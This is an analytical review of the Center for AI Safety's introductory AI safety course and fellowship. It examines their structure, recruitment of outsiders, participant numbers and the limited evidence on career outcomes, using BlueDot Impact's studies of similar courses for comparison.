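The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) returned to the fellowship format in 2026, two years after the course began. Its *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) invited scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields to San Francisco from June 1 to August 21. Each fellow received $25,000, plus travel and meals. CAIS wanted work on how advanced AI might change the distribution of wealth and power, how the public could hold developers accountable, and how states compete over technology.

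Applicants needed a record of high-quality research, but it did not have to be on AI. CAIS evidently expected that teaching an economist about AI would be easier than teaching an AI researcher economics. That is plausible for a professor with twenty years in the field, but less so for first-year graduate students, who were also eligible.

CAIS hoped for projects that could produce early results within three to six months. It also welcomed lecture series or courses for the fellow's own discipline, which could reach many people who would never apply to a safety program. By early December 2026, fifteen weeks after the fellowship ended, no published work credited to the fellowship seems to have appeared. Journals are slow and fellows only had to produce interim results by the end, so this is not yet a bad sign.

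### Are people or posts in short supply?

Recruits who don't already have a suitable job need an employer, and technical research now has many newcomers but few senior researchers who can supervise them. 80,000 Hours counted over a thousand people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026 alone. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations mostly wanted people who needed little supervision.

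*There should be more AI safety orgs* had already argued that the field was turning away too many capable applicants and needed more organizations to employ them. If so, a program that only attracts more applicants will increase the number turned away.

Experienced people from other professions also have trouble entering AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organizations or work in recruitment. One organization received 670 applications for a single position, yet positions often stayed open for months. Recruiters looked for signs of belonging, such as the right vocabulary or participation in well-known programs. In the comments, a public health specialist said several people in the field had described former government employees as too rigid for it. Most of the professionals came forward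 after an earlier article on the same subject, so people who had struggled may be overrepresented. But if their account is right, outsiders need employers to recognize their abilities as well as the way in that CAIS offers.

The case for recruiting outsiders is stronger in governance, though the evidence is thin. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships, at least a few of which had unfilled places, perhaps because too few applicants were qualified. MATS Research, which interviewed fewer people about governance, found that many technically strong candidates did not know how government works and could not learn it from reading alone. Someone with government experience, such as a former congressional aide, can learn the basics of AI from a textbook. This supports CAIS's decision to look outside machine learning, provided it reaches such people.

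The shortage of posts often doesn't affect academics. A law professor who starts writing about AI already has a salary, so they don't need a job at a safety organization. Some posts for younger scholars are also appearing. In 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advertised a $130,000 fellowship for people hoping to become law professors in the United States. The shortage is a strong objection to recruiting students who will need a job in AI safety, but a much weaker one to recruiting people who can work on the subject in their current jobs.

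### One author, many disciplines

A newcomer to AI safety doesn't necessarily need all the relevant disciplines, even if Hendrycks is right that no earlier text combined them. Research usually depends on a division of labor, and an economist can study competition between AI companies without learning how to find a Trojan in a neural network. *Math for AI safety* (2026) takes this approach with mathematicians, presenting open problems and inviting readers to pick one "whose language already feels like home". A mathematician can start work at once, whereas a lawyer who finishes the textbook's 49-page chapter on governance still has to find a question to work on. However, few problems in law or politics are as easy to state and hand over as a conjecture, and the textbook is better at explaining how the lawyer's question relates to everyone else's.

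A book by one author has consistent terms and a clear line of argument, but it also reflects that author's choices. Hendrycks omits many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, because he thinks others already cover them well. He does discuss bias and fairness, and he says that the book is not a definitive guide to all AI risks. In an endorsement, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, called it the most comprehensive exposition of "the case that AI raises catastrophic risks" and recommended it even to readers who disagree with some of its arguments. His description is fair, and newcomers should know that the book argues for this view.

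Two of CAIS's own philosophy fellows, Harding and Kirk-Giannini, have since objected to narrow views of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple definition, on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They argue that safety researchers and organizations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition, and that taking it seriously means judging all such work on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm. They are criticizing the field in general, and Hendrycks could reply that he left present harms to others to save space, without calling them unimportant. That is a good reply for a textbook, but it is less convincing for an introductory course meant to attract lawyers and social scientists, because many of them first became interested in AI through discrimination or privacy and may conclude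 that the field has no place for them.

Some outsiders are organizing around their own goals. The Harvard Gazette's *Announcing the launch of the Philosophy, AI, and Society Consortium* describes a group of philosophers that says it aims to promote human flourishing, social justice and stable democracy. CAIS has made the textbook easy to adapt. Smith (2025), in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, offered it, along with lecture slides for teachers, to researchers in social choice, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. A professor can assign the chapter on collective action problems alongside work by a critic of the prisoner's dilemma and leave out the rest of the book. People who take the course without such a teacher depend much more on Hendrycks's choices and on their facilitator.

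## How was the course meant to lead to careers, and has it?

The first cohort of AI Safety, Ethics and Society ran from July to October 2024, with applications due by May 31. The Center for AI Safety planned nine weeks of small-group discussion, followed by four weeks on a personal project. At around five hours a week, the course came to about 65 hours, including 20 for the project.

During the first nine weeks, participants read the textbook, watched lecture videos and met online in groups led by facilitators. The project was then meant to "extend their knowledge and support their next steps". One example CAIS gave was a short research exercise. Later cohorts kept roughly this plan, though the one in summer 2025 lasted twelve weeks instead of thirteen, and CAIS gave a certificate to those who finished.

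Apart from the project, CAIS promised little specific help with next steps. The *Take Action* page on the course website recommends newsletters, further courses, internships and ways to work on reducing AI risk. CAIS says there that the list is far from complete and that technical research and policy have the best-developed career paths. CAIS does not appear to have offered participants a mentor, individual career advice or introductions to employers.

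### From a project to research

A four-week, part-time project may help participants take the next step toward a research career, though it won't make them researchers. They could expand it into a workshop paper or include it in an application for a master's degree or a research fellowship. They would also learn whether they like the work before giving up a job for it.

The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* lists eight projects from two cohorts in 2025. One is a method for detecting when an attacker has hijacked a system of several AI agents. Another examines how the Gauss-Newton optimization method performs under adversarial attack, and a third proposes a rubric for judging how far to trust language model benchmarks. Any of these could be the start of a first paper. But the textbook explains AI without mathematics, so whoever did the Gauss-Newton project almost certainly knew the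 method before applying. The course could still have helped that person by drawing their attention to safety.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs similar online courses, has published more about what participants get out of a short project. Jones reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) that several people thought 20 hours was too short for anything substantial. Many got stuck on the programming and wanted more technical help. Participants often couldn't give each other useful feedback because they worked on different subjects. Jones judged that most participants' research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, had gone from "poor" to "okay". Hiring managers had told BlueDot that newcomers often lacked this ability, along with critical thinking and clear writing. CAIS's participants had about the same amount of time for their projects, so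 most of them would probably also need more training before being hired as researchers.

People could follow the course with other CAIS programs. The AI and Society Fellowship, which CAIS says let scholars choose their own research questions, would have suited an established researcher. A student could apply for its research scholarship. But CAIS has not said that either program favored people who had taken the course.

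There seems to be no public record of a participant moving from the course to a research fellowship, a degree or a research job. CAIS names each featured project's authors but doesn't say what they did next. The closest case is Chris Leong, a research fellow listed in the ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*. But Leong had worked for CAIS as a facilitator, possibly on another course, and had already been active in AI safety for years.

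### Policy and international relations

When CAIS launched the course, it said the course would particularly help people who wanted to understand how they could contribute through "research or other careers". It did not mention jobs in government or at think tanks. By 2025 it was looking for policy experts in political science and international relations. In May, Edson wrote to the mailing list of the European Political Science Association to invite academics and professionals in both fields to join the summer cohort (Edson, 2025, *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*). In October, Edson sent nearly the same message about the winter cohort.

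Edson's reason was that economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power between states and threaten peace. People who understood these issues could help shape international norms and make AI development more cooperative. CAIS wanted them to apply their existing skills to AI safety, which many could do in their current jobs. A diplomat, for instance, may already have more influence than any recent graduate CAIS could place in a ministry.

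Writing to a professional association is also a cheap way to find such people. BlueDot's advertisements for its June 2024 course cost about £228 per accepted applicant on LinkedIn and £345 on Twitter. However, Edson's October message went out only a week before the application deadline, which is short notice for a professor or official who has to set aside thirteen weeks. CAIS has not said how many political scientists applied or took part.

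There seems to have been no formal route from the course into government or into the CAIS Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm. The Action Fund could have been a natural destination, since in 2024 it met senators and members of the House and organized letters asking Congress to fund the government's work on AI. The Center for AI Safety's review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024), describes both this work and the course but does not connect them. BlueDot Impact's *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course* is more explicit about where its courses can lead. It directs people toward technical and policy work, and names the British and American AI Safety Institutes and the European Commission among the employers of its graduates.

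Some participants chose policy topics for their projects. Joseph Chiarenzelli wrote about empowering insiders to ensure AI safety, and Alexander Golubski about whether China would centralize its computing power by 2030. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe argued that countries could choose not to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the smartest people in almost every field. Sharpe pointed to earlier restraint over nuclear weapons in space and biological weapons, but admitted that limits on AI would be harder to verify.

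During a final review of the essay, Sharpe found a series of older posts that made many of the same points. Sharpe published it anyway, because the argument had still not entered general discussion. That is a good reason to publish an essay for the public, but someone who wanted to do policy research would have needed to know about those posts at the start, and an experienced supervisor could have pointed them out.

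All three of these projects came from the spring 2025 cohort. Edson had approached political scientists for the summer cohort, but both of the projects CAIS judged best in that cohort were technical. Two projects are too few to show that the appeal failed, and CAIS has published nothing else that would show whether it worked.

### How many people have taken part?

The record shows four cohorts.

| Cohort | Dates | Total participants reported by CAIS |
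|---|---|---|
| First | July–October 2024 | 240 in 2024 |
| Spring 2025 | Exact dates not stated | Over 500 by June 27, 2025 |
| Summer 2025 | June 23–September 14, 2025 | Not stated |
| Winter 2025 | November 3, 2025–February 1, 2026 | "1000+" by November 2026 |

The figure for June 2025 comes from Smith, a program manager at CAIS. The summer cohort had started four days earlier, and it isn't clear whether Smith included it.

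The largest figure is on the home page of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, which describes the course as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". CAIS does not say whether these people enrolled or finished. Four cohorts the size of the first would total 960 people, so the figure is plausible as a count of those who started. For 1,000 people to have finished, the later cohorts must have been much larger, or there must have been others that left no public trace. The phrase "future AI safety leaders" describes what CAIS hopes these people will become.

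CAIS does not appear to have announced a facilitated cohort starting in 2026. It still features the course on its home page and may run it again, but the course website now directs visitors to a shorter version on the online course platform Coursera.

### Taking the course without a group

The Coursera version is called Introduction to AI Safety. According to Hendrycks, it is free and abridges and updates the textbook. The first of its three modules covers what AI can do and what drives its progress, the second covers the main risks, and the third covers governance. On October 13, 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* announced "a new introductory course on AI safety", probably this one.

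A course like this can reach far more people, because CAIS doesn't need to find a facilitator for every few students. It is also easier to keep up to date, which matters because the textbook dates from 2024. But CAIS's descriptions don't mention discussion groups or a final project. BlueDot's participants said their discussions helped them understand the material, meet other people in the field and keep up with the reading. During the project, the weekly meetings helped mainly by making participants set themselves a goal and report on it.

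For someone hoping to change careers, the contacts and the project are probably the biggest loss. People can learn the arguments about AI risk from a video or a book, but they are much less likely to meet someone that way who tells them about a job, or to produce work they can show an employer. The shorter version may be enough for an economist who already has colleagues and knows how to write a paper.

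AISIG, a student group in the Netherlands, kept both the discussions and the project. AISIG's *Courses* announced that the group would teach AI Safety, Ethics and Society in Groningen during the 2024–2025 academic year. The group had previously taught the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum to more than 40 students over two years. It switched because CAIS's course covered more topics, including malicious use, accidents and the danger of people becoming too dependent on AI.

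AISIG planned two hours of discussion and two to four hours of reading a week, with facilitators giving feedback on a final project. It also added an event where students could question AI safety experts and make contacts. Because most of its students had either a technical or a legal background, it split them into a technical cohort and a governance cohort. Each still covered some of the other's material, and students could choose the cohort outside their own field. The split gave lawyers more time for case studies and programmers more time for the inner workings of models. But fewer lawyers and programmers may have talked to one another as a result, and those conversations are one of the attractions of an interdisciplinary course.

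### What happened to the participants?

CAIS has published no completion rate, participant survey or record of alumni careers for the course. It gives certificates to people who finish, so it presumably knows how many did. The menu on CAIS's *Field Building Projects* page links to impact reports for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025, when CAIS started three of the four known cohorts. One reader commented under the review of 2024 that the course had improved their understanding of the field.

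Similar courses suggest how many people might finish. In BlueDot's June 2024 course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project, up from 17% in February 2023 and 36% in March 2024. Jones thought the rise might be due to changes such as keeping people in the same group, giving them templates and asking them to set weekly goals. *AI Safety Collab 2025 local organizer sign ups open* (2025), an invitation to run local eight-week courses with an optional four-week project, reported a completion rate of 63%. If CAIS's course had the same rate and 1,000 people enrolled, about 630 would have finished.

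Careers are harder to study. Jones explained that even if BlueDot knew exactly what its graduates were achieving, it would still have to work out how much of that the course had caused. Many graduates also need years of further training before they have much effect. BlueDot nevertheless tried to follow the careers of people from an earlier course on AI alignment, and its study is the best available comparison for CAIS's course.

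BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers 342 people whom BlueDot offered places in 2022. BlueDot used their applications to judge whether they were already working on AI safety and what they planned to do. It later searched their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of such work, and sent them a survey in January 2024.

| Situation when they applied | Working roughly full time on AI safety at follow-up |
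|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 |
| Wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans | 85 |
| Had expressed no interest in an AI safety career | 20 |
| **Total** | **123 of 342** |

BlueDot reported that the share working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%, although 123 of 342 is closer to 36%. The increase of 105 people includes everyone who moved into the field, whatever their reason. BlueDot credited the course with about 20 of these moves, or 6% of the people it had offered places. It believed the other 85 found good jobs sooner and did them better because of the course, but they had already intended to enter the field.

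The course cost about £150,000 in total, or roughly £440 per student. That comes to around £1,400 for each of the 105 people who moved into AI safety, or £7,500 each if one counts only the 20.

Even the figure of 20 is a judgment about what people would have done without the course. BlueDot wrote at one point that *most* of the 20 would not otherwise have been working on AI safety, but counted all of them in its conclusion. The figure could be too high, because public interest in AI grew enormously after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway. It could also be too low, because many people with tentative plans never act on them. If the course was decisive for just a quarter of the 85, the number of moves it caused would roughly double. BlueDot could not check whether people who attended more sessions were more likely to move, because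 it had not reliably recorded attendance in 2022.

More recent information about similar courses doesn't establish whether they lead to careers. *Better Futures Fellowship* reports that various AI safety courses had more than 1,000 participants over eleven rounds and an average recommendation score of 8.97 out of 10, which shows that people liked them. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* lists Anthropic, NATO, the European Commission and CAIS itself among its alumni's employers, but doesn't say how many alumni work at each or whether they were there before they took a course.

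BlueDot's 6% can't be applied directly to CAIS, because many of BlueDot's students already wanted to work on alignment, whereas CAIS was trying to reach people with established careers in other fields. A smaller share of CAIS's audience would probably change jobs, but those who did would be less likely to have done so anyway. BlueDot's measure would also miss some of the results that CAIS wanted most. It counts people working full time on AI safety, so it would leave out a political scientist who starts spending a fifth of their time on AI and international security and teaches the subject to a hundred students a year.

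A better study would compare what participants worked on when they applied with what they published, taught or worked on a year or two later. It could also include applicants who narrowly missed a place, to give a rough idea of what people do without the course. The first cohort of 240 people finished more than two years ago, and BlueDot waited about that long before its survey, so CAIS could start with that cohort now.
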